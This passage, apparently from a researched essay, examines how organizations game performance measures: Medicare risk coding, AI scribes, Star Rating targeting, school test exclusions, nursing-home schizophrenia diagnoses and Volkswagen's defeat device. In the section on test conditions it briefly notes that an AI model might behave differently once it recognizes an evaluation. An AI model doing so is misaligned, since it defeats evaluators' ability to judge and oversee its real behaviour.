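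If doctors in traditional Medicare also recorded all 20 cases, CMS would set the basic price at $8,000 and the price of a kidney code at $3,000, and the overpayment would disappear. So the error comes from the difference in *coding intensity*, which is how completely a group's conditions are recorded as codes compared with those of a similar group. An insurer can't justify its payment by proving that its own records are accurate, because the price also depends on the records from traditional Medicare.

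The search helps Mr. Smith if his doctor learns of the obesity code and offers him treatment, and the insurer then has treatment costs to set against the extra $2,000. If the code goes only to CMS, the search changes only the payment. MedPAC proposes to distinguish these cases by checking for later care. Insurers could still use health risk assessments to improve treatment, but CMS would stop paying them for conditions that no doctor goes on to treat.

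### How much coding adds

The effect of coding is difficult to measure because people who join private plans may already be healthier or sicker than those who stay in traditional Medicare. The economists Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton (2020) dealt with this by studying whole counties. Switching to private plans doesn't make a county's residents sicker, so if the county's average risk score rises as more of them switch, the likely cause is how their conditions are recorded. In MedPAC's summary of their results, scores rose about 6% faster than in traditional Medicare in the first year after a person joined a private plan, and about 2% faster in the second. The paper predates today's language models, so the effect it measured came from people, financial incentives and older software.

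MedPAC uses a simpler method. It assumes that people of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and residence (nursing home or community) are equally sick on average in both systems, and it attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding. This would overstate the effect of coding if private plans attracted sicker people within each group, and understate it if they attracted healthier ones.

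MedPAC projects that private-plan scores in 2026 will be about 10% higher than those of comparable people in traditional Medicare. The difference was 17% in 2023, and the fall is mostly due to a revised payment model. After the 5.9% cut, the scores will still be about 4% too high (1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.04), which will cost Medicare $22 billion. MedPAC's estimate for 2025 is $28 billion, which KFF gives as the 2026 figure. MedPAC puts the total cost from 2007 to 2026 at $233 billion. Chart reviews and health risk assessments accounted for about half of the coding difference in 2023.

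The insurers' side disputes these numbers. A memo for the advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance, *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), cites a CMS staff analysis that puts the difference at only 1.5% to 2%. But KFF points out that the staff applied the new payment model to 2022 data. Their figure therefore leaves out four years of growth in coding and is consistent with MedPAC's 4% for 2026.

Other research cited by MedPAC helps to show whether the higher scores reflect sicker people. Using laboratory results and medical records, Oseran and colleagues found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare, although diabetes was. But in the data that insurers submit for payment, Kronick and colleagues found obesity recorded 96% more often than in traditional Medicare, and moderate (stage 3) kidney disease 56% more often. For these two conditions,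 the gap in recorded diagnoses is much larger than any gap in health. Traditional Medicare may be missing real cases, private insurers may be reporting false ones, or both.

Meyers and colleagues studied what happened when a patient's doctor joined a corporate primary-care practice. These practices often receive a share of the insurer's revenue, so they gain from higher risk scores. The scores of their private-plan patients rose by 25% within two years and by 35% within five. The patients didn't use correspondingly more care. A separate risk score calculated from their prescriptions didn't rise either, though it should have risen somewhat if they had really become a third sicker. The prescription score is an *audit measure*, a second measurement of the same outcome that carries no reward.

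Insurers differ widely in how much they code. Among the ten largest in 2024, average scores ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare to about 20% above it. Eight organizations of various sizes were more than 20% above. About 16% of members were in organizations that coded so little that the across-the-board cut left those organizations underpaid. Since all these insurers work under the same formula, the incentive can't alone explain the differences, which must also depend on what each company has built to find diagnoses and how hard it pushes its doctors.

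### Hospitals and AI note-taking

Hospitals and doctors can also earn more by recording more diagnoses, and in this case the insurers are the ones who object. An insurer usually pays for a hospital stay according to its *diagnosis-related group*, a category that depends mainly on the patient's illness or operation. A secondary diagnosis, such as anemia, can move the stay into a more expensive category. For an office visit, the doctor bills for one of several levels of complexity.

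An *ambient scribe* is software that listens to the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the clinical note. Coding software scans the note, test results and older records, and suggests what to bill. Scribes have value apart from billing. In a study of 263 clinicians cited by Trilliant Health, the share with burnout fell from 52% to 39% after 30 days of using one. But vendors also sell both products as a way to make money. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a scribe vendor that claims an extra $13,000 a year per clinician, and a coding vendor that promises a five-to-one return on the first day.

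Trilliant Health looked at billing from 2018 to 2024 in six large health systems that had announced they were using ambient scribes. In all six, doctors billed a larger share of visits at the higher levels. The share rose by about 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and 12 to 20 points for new ones. At one system, it rose from 61% to 80% for new patients.

It is hard to say how much of this the scribes caused. Trilliant had no comparison group of systems without them, and most adoption came near the end of the period. New national guidelines in 2021 also changed how doctors choose a billing level, basing it on the difficulty of the medical decisions or the total time spent. Trilliant's earlier figures show a similar trend in physicians' offices generally, where the share of visits billed at the second-highest level for established patients rose from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in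 2023.

Trilliant thinks the most likely explanation is that scribes produce fuller notes and that doctors used to bill for less than they had done. It considers fraud unlikely because fraud on this scale would require software companies or unrelated groups of doctors to conspire. Trilliant may be right about fraud, but gaming is still possible. If many hospitals buy products that vendors have designed to increase revenue, billing can rise everywhere without anyone conspiring or lying.

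Wennberg and colleagues examined hospital stays instead, using claims from Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers between April 2022 and March 2025. They wrote their analysis for Blue Health Intelligence, the company that MedPAC had cited for using AI to find profitable charts on the insurers' behalf. Inpatient spending per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024, and they attribute about a fifth of that rise to more intensive coding without a matching increase in care.

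The growth was uneven across hospitals. In the tenth of hospitals where complex stays increased fastest, the share of stays that were complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8%. In the rest, it rose from 51.2% to 55.4%. The first group was selected for its fast increase, so a large rise was guaranteed, and some of it may have been a recovery from an unusually low start. But the group ended well above the others, so catching up can't be the whole explanation.

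The clearest example is anemia caused by blood loss after childbirth. Wennberg and colleagues compared how often hospitals recorded it with how often they gave transfusions, a common treatment:

| | Anemia recorded, 2022 | Anemia recorded, 2025 | Transfusions, 2022 | Transfusions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals where the diagnosis grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

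The paper describes transfusions in the high-growth hospitals as flat, although the rate rose by half. Anemia diagnoses rose much more, tripling. These hospitals started with 5 recorded cases of anemia per transfusion, when the others had about 7, and finished with about 10. This fits both sides of the argument, because the high-growth hospitals had probably been under-recording anemia but then went well past the others' level.

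One insurer audited the charts of maternity patients at a hospital system where the share of maternity stays with an anemia diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. Fewer than 20% of the cases it examined met the clinical criteria. This is more direct evidence than any comparison of billing rates. But the audit covered only one system, which stood out for its extreme growth, and the insurer had a financial interest in the result because it had been paying the bills.

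Neither the audit nor the wider analysis shows that AI was responsible. Wennberg and colleagues didn't identify which hospitals used the software, but inferred its role from the timing of the growth and its concentration in particular hospitals and diagnoses. They also cite research that found similar increases between 2012 and 2019, when human coders did most of the work. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), the insurers' trade body, nevertheless estimated that about $2.3 billion of spending nationwide may be tied to "AI-enabled coding practices". In September 2026, it published a further estimate of about $942 million over two years (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Because there is no measure of who used AI, these figures are better read as estimates of what more intensive coding costs, whatever the cause.

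One reply from the hospitals' side, RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, accuses the Blue Cross researchers of misunderstanding the rules for reporting a secondary diagnosis. A hospital can properly report anemia that it monitored with blood tests or treated with iron, so the code isn't false just because the patient had no transfusion. This is a fair criticism of the billing comparison, but it doesn't explain the findings of the audit, which used clinical criteria.

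In *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026), the American Hospital Association (AHA) argues that patients really are sicker. It points to an aging population, the movement of simpler cases out of hospitals and changes in the coding guidelines. It also cites a rise of about 5% in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. But that index is an average of the payment weights of hospitals' own diagnosis-related groups, so more intensive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker.

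The AHA adds that people still check what the software proposes, and that hospitals have a legal duty to code correctly. Its March letter to CMS suggests that those checks aren't enough on their own. AHA (2026) recommended that vendors test AI coding tools for hallucinations, which here would include a diagnosis that the patient's record doesn't support.

The association's argument is stronger when it accuses insurers of inconsistency. It says several insurers describe their members as sicker when Medicare is paying, then use automated tools to cut hospitals' payments for treating the same kinds of patients.

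A health system could get better evidence by giving scribes to randomly chosen doctors and comparing their bills with those of colleagues still waiting for one. Trilliant also notes that an ambient scribe leaves a digital record of each visit, which an auditor could compare with the bill. The record would show whether the doctor discussed a billed condition and how long the visit took. This would be a much better check than counting transfusions, though the auditor would still have to decide whether a true diagnosis that was mentioned once and never treated should cost the insurer anything.

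## Choosing which cases to help and which to count

Many official scores are percentages, such as the share of women who had a mammogram or the share of pupils who passed a test. An organization can raise a percentage without improving its work overall, either by concentrating on the few cases it needs to reach a threshold or by removing bad cases from the count.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 members who should get a mammogram, 78% of them have had one, and the next cut point is 80%. The insurer needs 200 more screenings to reach it. Leaving rounding aside, the first 199 don't change its star rating for the measure, and the 200th adds a star. Further screenings add nothing unless the insurer reaches the cut point after that. It could also reach 80% by removing 250 unscreened women from the measure, since 7,800 is 80% of 9,750.

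The 200 screenings are an improvement if they catch cancers early. Excluding 250 women from the count helps none of them, though some exclusions are correct. For example, the measure leaves out women who have had a double mastectomy, so an insurer that finds these operations in its records makes its rate more accurate.

### How software plans a Star Rating

An insurer can use software to do this arithmetic for dozens of measures at once. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Supercharge Your Star Rating Improvement Efforts Using Machine Learning*, by two employees of the technology company CitiusTech, describes the procedure.

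The software starts by forecasting the contract's score on each measure from its past results. It also has to forecast the cut points, which CMS doesn't calculate until after the year of care has ended. One way is to predict the scores of every competing contract and run CMS's method on them, but errors in the predictions carry through to the result. The other is to predict each cut point directly. Last year's cut points are a poor guide, because Pifer Parduhn reports a consultancy's count that only a third of those in the 2027 draft were unchanged.

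The insurer then chooses which measures to work on. The CitiusTech paper suggests mixed-integer programming, a way to find the best plan when some quantities, such as stars, must be whole numbers. The insurer can enter the cost and difficulty of each measure, and the program can favor plans with as few measures as possible. A simple version would find the cheapest set of extra work that brings the weighted average of the stars to at least 3.75.

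Here is an invented contract with four measures within reach of another star:

| Measure | Weight | Patients counted | Rate now | Next cut point | Extra patients needed | Cost per extra patient | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 1 | 10,000 | 78% | 80% | 200 | $50 | $10,000 |
| Colon cancer screening | 1 | 4,000 | 86% | 90% | 160 | $100 | $16,000 |
| Eye exams for diabetes | 1 | 3,000 | 75% | 83% | 240 | $75 | $18,000 |
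| Blood pressure under control | 3 | 5,000 | 79% | 82% | 150 | $240 | $36,000 |

Mammograms are the cheapest way to gain one point of weighted stars, at $10,000 compared with $12,000 for blood pressure. But suppose the contract's average is 3.72 and nothing else will raise it. With a total weight of 81, the contract needs three more points to pass 3.75. The three measures with a weight of one would together provide those points for $44,000, while blood pressure alone would provide them for $36,000. The program therefore spends everything on blood pressure and nothing on mammograms, although 200 screenings would have cost less than a third as much.

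If the contract has 40,000 members and a fourth star brings in $390 for each, the star is worth $15.6 million a year. The costs in the table are guesses, but the plan would pay for itself even if they were a hundred times higher. *Summary of 2026 Medicare Advantage and Part D Star Ratings* (2025), a yearly review by the actuarial firm Wakely, focuses on contracts with four stars or more because of this jump in payment.

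Once the insurer has its list of measures, the software ranks members and doctors by how likely they are to respond. CitiusTech advises also giving weight to how many services each member is missing and how much those services matter for the rating. "High-value" members then get several contacts. Baltimore Health Analytics' *Medicare Advantage Star Ratings*, a page advertising similar services, offers to rank members by how likely they are to engage and by the estimated return on contacting them.

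The members most likely to get screened after a call may not be the ones a call helps most. Suppose Anna has an 85% chance of getting a mammogram without a call and a 90% chance with one. For Ruth, a call raises the chance from 10% to 30%. A ranking by likelihood puts Anna first, but calling Ruth produces four times as many extra screenings on average. If the insurer calls Anna and credits the software with her mammogram, it will overestimate what the software achieved. Ranking members by how much a call helps would put Ruth first, but neither ranking takes into account which woman is more likely to have cancer, because the measure counts every woman equally.

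The last step is documentation. A mammogram raises the rate only if the insurer has a record of it, so an insurer that connects to doctors' record systems can add screenings it didn't know about. This makes the rate more accurate without changing anyone's care.

These descriptions show what companies sell, but neither gives figures on whether the tools raised a rating or improved care. Insurers could find out fairly easily. The CitiusTech writers recommend A/B tests, which try different kinds of outreach on different groups. If an insurer also chose a random group of members not to call, it would learn how many extra screenings the calls produced. It should also check whether care got worse on the measures it didn't choose.

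An insurer that aims just above the four-star threshold has little protection when the threshold moves. *Fluctuating Star Ratings and Medicare Advantage Bonuses* followed 552 contracts between 2015 and 2025. About 74% of them reached four stars at least once, but they were at that level in only 42% of the years observed. The average contract crossed the threshold 1.6 times, and contracts fell below it about as often as they rose above it. Narrow targeting could produce this pattern, but so could luck and changes to the formula. The figures also cover all contracts, regardless of what software the insurers used.

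### Pupils near the pass mark

Schools face the same incentive when the state rates them on the share of pupils who pass. A pupil who moves from just below the pass mark to just above it raises the rate, but one who improves a lot and still fails does not.

The economists Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach looked for this effect in Chicago in *Left Behind by Design* (2010). The city's 1996 accountability program and the federal No Child Left Behind Act, which followed in 2002, both judged schools by how many pupils reached a set standard. Neal and Schanzenbach compared pupils who took the tests under each new system with earlier pupils who had started from similar scores. Reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range, but roughly the weakest fifth gained little or nothing.

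The standard differed between programs and grades, and the pattern of gains differed with it. This suggests that teachers were giving more attention to pupils close to the current standard, rather than that weak pupils simply benefit less from any reform. Neal and Schanzenbach inferred this from test scores rather than from watching lessons. They describe the behavior of teachers and principals, with no machine learning involved.

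A model that predicts test scores could make this kind of selection more precise. Many American schools already use predictive models, but the best-studied one directed attention to a different group, the pupils least likely to finish high school on time. Wisconsin ran this Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, using machine learning to estimate each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating on time. It used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, family income and school size. The state recommended that schools start with the pupils at highest risk.

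*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the predictions sorted pupils well. About 97% of pupils labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high risk.

The researchers used the system's own threshold to test whether the labels helped pupils. A pupil got the high-risk label if the predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of about three percentage points, was below 78.5%. Pupils just below the threshold should be almost identical to those just above it, apart from the label. The high-risk label appeared to raise the chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 12, so the label may have helped a lot or not at all.

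The result may have been weak partly because the schools didn't know what to do with the labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave them no rules for acting on the scores and didn't systematically record what help pupils received. Perdomo and colleagues also describe a randomized trial of early-warning systems in 73 schools in three other Midwestern states. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but the share of pupils with low grades hadn't changed.

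The Wisconsin system could also rank pupils in the wrong order. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, it gave White pupils a predicted chance of graduating of around 35% and non-White pupils close to 60%. A school that helped pupils with the lowest predictions first would have reached the White pupils first, although both groups were at equal risk.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could have done just as well by sending help to whole schools, without individual predictions. Within a school, facts about individual pupils added little to the forecast, and five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. They warn that this may not hold in places that are less segregated by income or otherwise very different, such as New York City.

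A school with a model's predictions could sort pupils by how close they are to a pass mark instead of by risk. The Wisconsin evidence doesn't show schools doing this.

### When helping borderline cases is sensible

Concentrating on borderline cases can be good triage. After a disaster, doctors prioritize patients whom treatment can save over those who would live or die regardless. Similarly, an hour of teaching may do most for a pupil who has nearly understood a topic, and a nurse with 500 calls to make has good reason to start with people who might answer.

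The comparison with triage depends on whether crossing the threshold matters to the person or only to the rating. Suppose a tutor has 20 hours to spend on one of two pupils. The first is 3 points below the pass mark and would gain 4 points, while the second is 25 below and would gain 10. If pupils need to pass in order to graduate, helping the first may well be right. If the test serves only to grade the school, a tutor who helps the first gives up 6 points of learning for a better pass rate.

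By this standard, the case for targeting Star Ratings cut points is weak. A cut point depends on how other insurers performed, and the mammogram that gets an insurer past it helps the patient no more than the one before it helped someone else. An insurer with a limited budget still has to choose between mammograms and blood pressure control. Choosing based on cut points does little harm if both would do about the same good, but it does harm when one would have prevented many more deaths.

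A manager can check her reasons by asking whether she would help the same people if the threshold moved by two points. A doctor treating dangerously high blood pressure would still treat the same patients. In Chicago, the choice of whom to help seems to have depended on the threshold, since the gains shifted with the standard.

### Keeping pupils out of the test

In the 1990s, Texas rated its schools mainly on test results, for all pupils together and for groups defined by race and poverty. A single group with a low pass rate could hold down a school's rating. Schools could exempt some pupils from the test, such as those in special education, and the ratings gave them a reason to exempt pupils who were likely to fail.

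Some exemptions are fair, and a rise in exemptions could mean that more pupils need them. To account for this, Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, worked out which exemptions would help a school's rating most under the state's rules. They then compared changes in exemption rates between groups in the same school, between schools and between versions of the rules. We would not expect a real increase in disability to follow the rating formula so closely. Cullen and Reback found "a moderate degree of strategic behavior".

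*Accountability Texas-style* (Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond, 2008) describes several ways in which low-achieving pupils were left out of the test results. In elementary schools, some had special-education or language exemptions, and others had missing scores. Scores on the state test rose, but a second test with no rewards attached didn't show the same gains. High schools gave the test in tenth grade, so pupils who never reached that grade couldn't lower the pass rate. As tenth-grade scores rose, the number of ninth-graders who repeated the year or disappeared from school also rose sharply.

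Texas later required schools to include special-education pupils in their ratings. The economist Guesung Choi, using records of all public-school pupils from 1994 to 2019, found that schools responded by exempting more of these pupils from tests, especially those with low earlier scores. The exemptions made these pupils less likely to graduate and, later, to have jobs. All three Texas studies concern decisions made by school staff rather than by software.

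### Merging contracts

Insurers removed contracts from the count by merging them into others. Until Congress changed the rules in 2018, everyone in the merged contract took on the surviving contract's rating, even if that contract was much smaller. The company already knew both ratings when it decided to merge.

MedPAC (2018) counted 140 contract mergers from 2013 to 2017, of which 108 moved members from a contract without a bonus to one with a bonus. About 4 million people were in bonus contracts only because of mergers, more than 30% of all members in contracts with at least four stars. The two largest companies accounted for nearly 90% of the members that insurers moved in this way. In one case, UnitedHealth merged contracts with 380,000 members into a four-star contract with 20,000.

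Absorbing a low-rated contract might lower the surviving contract's rating within a few years, but the insurer could then merge again. Humana's contract H6609 absorbed 19 others and grew to nearly 800,000 members in 35 states. When H6609's rating fell to three and a half stars, Humana merged it into H5216, a four-star contract with 50,000 members. H5216 was the large contract whose own drop in rating later lowered Humana's ratings for 2025.

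Mergers also misled people who were choosing a plan. After one merger, shoppers in Missouri saw the rating of a contract in Virginia. Combining regions can hide large differences between them. In a Humana contract that covered 23 states, 66% of women had been screened for breast cancer, but the rate was 52% in Kansas and Oklahoma and 72% in Florida.

Administrative convenience doesn't explain why so many mergers ended with a bonus, though insurers also had ordinary reasons to merge. A single contract is easier to run, and CMS had encouraged mergers for years, at one point inviting insurers to merge contracts it might otherwise have terminated for low ratings.

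David Meyers and colleagues (2021) used the mergers to study whether higher ratings go with better care. According to HealthPayerIntelligence, they found that merged plans gained 0.7 stars on average, compared with 0.1 for other plans, and that members of merged plans became more likely to go to a highly rated hospital when they needed one. *Medicare Advantage Star Ratings* (2021), a response in the journal *Health Affairs*, objects that a merger may change only the contract number, leaving people in the same plan. If so, something else must explain the shift to better hospitals, such as a change in the plan's network around the same time.

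The Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018 changed the calculation for mergers that CMS approves from 2019 onward. The rating of the combined contract must now reflect an average of the old contracts, weighted by enrollment. If UnitedHealth's 380,000 members had been in contracts with 3.5 stars, the average would have been

(20,000 × 4 + 380,000 × 3.5) / 400,000 = 3.525,

which rounds to three and a half stars and earns no bonus. CMS later dealt with missing scores as well. Under a rule that Wakely (2024) describes, if a contract has no score on a measure because of a problem with the integrity of its data, CMS enters a zero in the average. Otherwise an insurer could benefit from a merger in which the worst figures were missing.

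The law removes the largest rewards, but an insurer can still gain from averaging. If a contract with 60,000 members averages 4.2 and one with 40,000 averages 3.4, the combined average is 3.88, enough for four stars and a bonus for all 100,000 people. MedPAC had proposed the broader solution of rating each local area separately, however insurers arrange their contracts.

Insurers can also influence who joins. Fioretti and Wang (2021) found that highly rated insurers responded to the bonuses by varying their premiums between counties in a way that attracted healthier members. This benefited insurers because the ratings didn't fully adjust for members' health. As a result, people in the least healthy counties had fewer low-priced, highly rated plans to choose from.

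### Schizophrenia diagnoses in nursing homes

The most harmful exclusions on record are probably in nursing homes. Some homes give antipsychotic drugs to residents with dementia because sedated residents are easier for staff to manage. The Food and Drug Administration hasn't approved the drugs for dementia and warns that they increase the risk of death in elderly patients who have it.

To discourage misuse of antipsychotics, CMS publishes the percentage of each nursing home's long-stay residents who receive them. This percentage became part of the homes' star ratings in 2015, according to *How the DNS Can Lead Risk Mitigation for Schizophrenia Diagnoses*, from the nurses' association AAPACN. The measure excludes residents with schizophrenia, because antipsychotics are a standard treatment for it. A home can therefore lower its rate by diagnosing a resident with schizophrenia and continuing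 the drug.

Schizophrenia usually appears in the teens or early adulthood and rarely begins in old age. Yet the number of residents with an unsupported schizophrenia diagnosis, meaning one that the home reported but the resident's Medicare claims didn't show, nearly tripled from 2015 to 2019. The patient-safety organization ECRI (2022) summarizes this finding from a report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services.

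HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026) describes how homes did this, drawing on CMS inspections of 40 homes. At one home, the reported rate of antipsychotic use fell from more than 80% to 5% within a few years as staff added schizophrenia diagnoses. If nobody stopped taking the drugs, a home with 80 of its 100 residents on them would have to label about 79 of those 80 with schizophrenia to report a rate of 5%. The measure would then count only 21 residents, one of them on an antipsychotic.

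Staff were often open about the purpose. One director of nursing told inspectors that "schizophrenia will fix the Quality Measures". A nurse practitioner at another home added the diagnosis for dozens of residents in one day. Some homes sent CMS "corrections" to accurate records, claiming the originals contained typing errors. Company officials instructed two homes to diagnose schizophrenia in residents on antipsychotics who had any of more than 200 other conditions, including alcoholism, epilepsy and coma.

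Software played a small part in this. At some homes, the electronic record system displayed an alert when a resident had a prescription for an antipsychotic but no schizophrenia diagnosis, and nurses responded by adding the diagnosis. Such an alert needs only a simple rule, not machine learning, and other homes got the same result with printed lists of names.

The inspector general chose 40 inspections because they focused on this problem, so they can't show how common it is. But they leave little doubt about why these homes added the diagnoses, which billing data alone can't show.

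The false diagnoses also hurt residents directly. Some clinicians mistook symptoms of infections and other urgent illnesses for schizophrenia. Residents with dementia missed proper treatment for it, including care without drugs. Pharmacists are supposed to question antipsychotics prescribed without good reason, but a schizophrenia diagnosis kept them from doing so. Families often didn't know about the diagnosis, which could be passed on to every later doctor.

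CMS announced audits of schizophrenia coding in nursing homes in January 2023. It conducts them off-site, according to a notice to doctors from the Georgia Composite Medical Board (2023). Advisory Board (2023) reports that a home that fails has its quality score cut to one star. The home doesn't face an immediate fine, but CMS passes the findings to state inspectors. Cutting the score takes away what the home gained from miscoding, at least if the auditors find the miscoding.

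CMS has also changed the data behind the drug measure, which used to come only from the homes. The Center for Medicare Advocacy cites inspector general figures showing that about 249,000 long-stay residents had a Medicare drug claim for an antipsychotic in 2018, and that homes had failed to report the drug for 5% of them. Since January 2026, the published measure has also used insurance claims, according to CMS's *MDS 3.0 QM User’s Manual Version 18 Errata* (2026). CMS expected the change to raise the national rate from 14.64% to 16.98%, according to Provider Magazine's *Understanding the Long Stay Antipsychotic Quality Measure*.

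Claims data make it harder to hide a prescription, but residents with schizophrenia are still left out of the measure. AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User’s Guide* (2026), from the nursing homes' trade association, reports that CMS adjusted the calculation in April to exclude every resident with a history of schizophrenia. The HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) wants CMS to do more to prevent false diagnoses, to use its data to find suspicious homes, and to make sure families know when a resident receives an antipsychotic. CMS neither accepted nor rejected these recommendations, and OIG lists all three as not yet carried out.

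Dropping the exemption would remove the reason for false diagnoses, but it would also penalize homes that care for people who really have schizophrenia. Some of those homes might then stop admitting them, which would be another way of choosing whom to count.

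## Performance that appears only under test conditions

A nursing home that calls in extra nurses for the week of its inspection may give its residents better care that week. But the rating should describe care on an ordinary day, and the extra nurses leave when the inspectors do. The inspectors' notes are still accurate for that week, unlike records that contain false schizophrenia diagnoses.

A rated party may perform well only under test conditions for two reasons. In *test detection*, the rated party can tell when someone is measuring and behaves differently the rest of the time, as an AI model might if it recognized an evaluation. In *narrow training*, the rated party behaves the same way all the time but has learned something that works only on the test, like a pupil who can solve a problem only in the wording the state uses. A surprise visit exposes test detection, but an auditor needs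 a different test to expose narrow training, because a well-drilled pupil does just as well if the same kind of test comes a month early.

### How Volkswagen's software recognized a test

Before a carmaker can sell a model in the United States, it must show that the car meets limits on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The car runs on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The fixed schedule allows results to be compared between cars, but also makes the test easy to recognize.

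Diesel engines produce more NOx than gasoline engines. According to a UC San Diego news release, the car's computer sometimes has to sacrifice performance or fuel economy to limit these emissions. A manufacturer that could identify the test could therefore pass it and still sell a car that performed better on the road.

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues analyzed the engine software to see how Volkswagen managed this. The program tracked how far the car had gone since the engine started and compared that with the distance it would have covered under the standard test schedules. The full emission controls stayed on while the car stayed close to one of these schedules. Once it deviated from all of them, as it soon would on almost any real journey, the software switched to its road settings. Some versions also checked the steering wheel, which hardly turns when a car is tested on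 rollers. People wrote these fixed rules without machine learning, and the manufacturer activated them by entering parameters.

With the road settings, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found the problem by measuring the exhaust of cars in use, not by reading the code. The cars emitted far more NOx than the laboratory results implied. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation. By then, the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* alleged, the software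 was in diesel cars from seven model years.

The EPA then told manufacturers that it would add tests designed to look for such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. One way to look for it is to make small changes to the test conditions that shouldn't affect the results. ICCT (2019) describes laboratory and road tests of two vehicles whose emissions jumped after small changes in the surrounding temperature. The behavior of their emission controls also varied with the length of the test and how testers had prepared the car.

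A jump like that doesn't prove that a manufacturer broke the law, because a car may legally reduce its emission controls under some conditions, such as to protect the engine. ICCT (2016) notes that American rules require manufacturers to list every device that does this, justify it and state the conditions it senses, and that European rules differed on how a manufacturer obtained the exemption and on penalties. After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard, according to an article from the University of Michigan. Many of the manufacturers hadn't hidden their devices and said the exemptions covered them.

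### The legal gap between laboratory and road

Carmakers can also do well on a test without software that detects it. European fuel-economy rules used to give them much freedom in preparing the test car, including its tires and weight. A car with the best permitted tires and no optional equipment really does use less fuel on the test rollers, but few buyers drive a car equipped that way.

Cars normally use somewhat more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, since a laboratory test leaves out traffic jams and cold mornings. A gap that grows once the score begins to matter is better evidence of gaming. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, found that the gap grew after the European Union began to regulate cars' carbon emissions. By the 2014 model year it averaged more than 50%, so a car officially rated at 5 liters per 100 kilometers would use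 over 7.5 on the road. They estimate that about 65% of the fuel-economy gains measured in laboratories since the policy began were false, so if the official figure fell by 2 liters, actual consumption fell by about 0.7.

The Cato Institute's *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, a summary of this research, values the missing emission cuts at $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014, using a price of $40 per ton of carbon. This equals about 30 million tons over the lifetimes of each year's new cars. The gaming responsible was mostly within the rules.

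Car buyers may still have benefited from the gaming. Their fuel bills were higher than the label implied, but gaming a test costs a manufacturer less than building a more efficient engine, and competition leads manufacturers to pass some of that saving on in lower prices. In most of Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, buyers gained on balance even when the label misled them, while everyone else was harmed by the added damage to the climate.

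The gap grew much less in the United States. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road International* (2017) attributes this to American enforcement, which included penalties for manufacturers that misstated fuel economy, while the EU had no central authority that could fine them or order recalls. That explanation is plausible, but the two markets also differ in test procedures and the number of diesels sold.

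### Nursing homes before and after the inspectors

Until April 2018, Medicare's star ratings for nursing homes used staffing figures that the homes reported for the two weeks before an annual inspection. Inspections are unannounced, but homes could sometimes anticipate them. CMS then switched to daily payroll records that cover the whole year.

Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski (2019) used the new payroll records to track daily staffing at 15,399 nursing homes. In HealthDay's (2019) summary of their findings, staffing rose in the week before an inspection, peaked during the inspection and then fell. According to McKnight's *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*, about 70% of homes had reported more staff under the old system than their payrolls showed. KFF Health News' *'Like A Ghost Town'*, which used much the same records, put the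 average drop from the old figures to the payroll figures at 12%.

The nursing homes objected to the comparison, and an official of their trade association likened it to comparing Fahrenheit with Celsius. The payroll system deducts meal breaks and can leave out the hours that salaried staff work beyond 40 a week. Geng and her co-authors acknowledged the problem with salaried staff but pointed out that four in five employees are paid by the hour. The objection doesn't affect the rise around inspections, because that rise appears within the payroll records, which count hours the same way every day.

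*Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) found that on the peak day a home adds about 10 hours of work by nurses and nearly 7 by nurse assistants. Staffing averages 3.85 hours per resident per day, according to *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019). A home with 80 residents would therefore have about 308 staff hours on a normal day, and the extra 17 hours would be a rise of roughly 5%. If so, temporary staff explain less than half of the 12% drop. The rest would come from inflated reports, different counting rules or both.

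Homes can also raise the ratio of staff to residents by having fewer residents. Chen and Dillender found that new admissions fell by 9% on the peak day and that temporary discharges rose by 4%. Most of the discharged residents had a short hospital stay and then returned to the same home. Nearly all the changes disappeared as soon as the inspection ended. Managers made these decisions, and there is no sign in the research that software drove them.

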